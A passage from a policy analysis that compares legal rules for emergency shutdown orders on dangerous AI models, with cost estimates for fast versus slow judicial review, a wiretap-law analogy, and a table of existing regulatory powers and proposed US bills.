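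In this example, the speed of the ruling affects the cost more than the choice of rule does. Cutting the wait from 60 days to five reduces the cost by more than 90 percent under both rules. With a 10 percent warning, the worse rule with a five-day ruling costs $45 million, far less than the better rule with a 60-day ruling. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act that ran for its full 45 days would cost $405 million.

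A hurried judge will make more mistakes. Suppose the five-day ruling on a 10 percent warning is wrong one time in ten, whether or not the model is dangerous, and a full hearing corrects the mistake on day 60. The total cost rises to about $102 million under court first and $122 million under order first, still well below the cost of waiting 60 days for the first ruling. Under court first, waiting would cost less only if the quick ruling were wrong more than a third of the time.

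The least reliable number in the calculation is the size of the harm. If the disaster would cost $500 billion, a warning with a 2 percent chance of being true is enough to justify acting first. For a threat to human survival, almost any warning would be enough. Frazier's concern is strongest here, because an official allowed to both imagine the disaster and estimate its probability can justify nearly any order. Someone else therefore needs to check the estimate soon after the order takes effect.

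The rule also affects which warnings officials act on. Officials who must persuade a judge before issuing an order have a reason to test the model and discard weak reports. They may issue an order based on a rumour if doing so has no downside for them and no judge will see it for weeks.

American wiretapping law combines the two rules. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent at once, but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance must stop. An AI law could likewise make a shutdown order lapse after a week unless a judge confirmed it. Officials could then act within the hour, and the government rather than the developer would have to go to court. In the example, the week before the ruling would cost $63 million for a 10 percent warning and $49 million for a 30 percent one.

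Neither House bill works this way. The Homeland Security bill leaves an order in force unless the company gets it lifted. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lapses, but a judge cannot decide whether the evidence was good enough. The table compares the American proposals with existing powers. Emergency authorisation of medicines and article 46 permit an activity, while the other powers restrict or stop one.

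| Power | Who decides first | Finding required | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate order to a nuclear company | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation was wilful | None | Agency judges, then a court |
| Emergency authorisation of a medicine | FDA, after the health secretary's declaration | Product "may be effective", benefits outweigh risks and no adequate approved alternative is available | Until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it | Courts usually cannot review it |
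| Emergency order in aviation | Federal Aviation Administration | Safety requires immediate action | None, but the appeal has a deadline | Separate board, in 5 days on the emergency and 60 on the whole case |
| Article 46 of the EU AI Act | National authority, though police may start first | Exceptional reasons, and the system meets the Act's requirements | "Limited period" with no maximum | Other governments have 15 days to object, but the Commission has no deadline |
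| June 2026 export order | Commerce Department | Department's own judgment of the security risk | None, but withdrawn after 18 days | No deadline |
| Homeland Security bill | Homeland security secretary | A covered incident has occurred | None | Same secretary in 5 days, then a court with no deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Department hearing, then a court once the order is final |
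| Anthropic's draft bill | Court | Imminent catastrophic risk | None reported | Judge rules before the model goes offline |
| California's recommendations | State government | "An emergency" | None announced | None announced |
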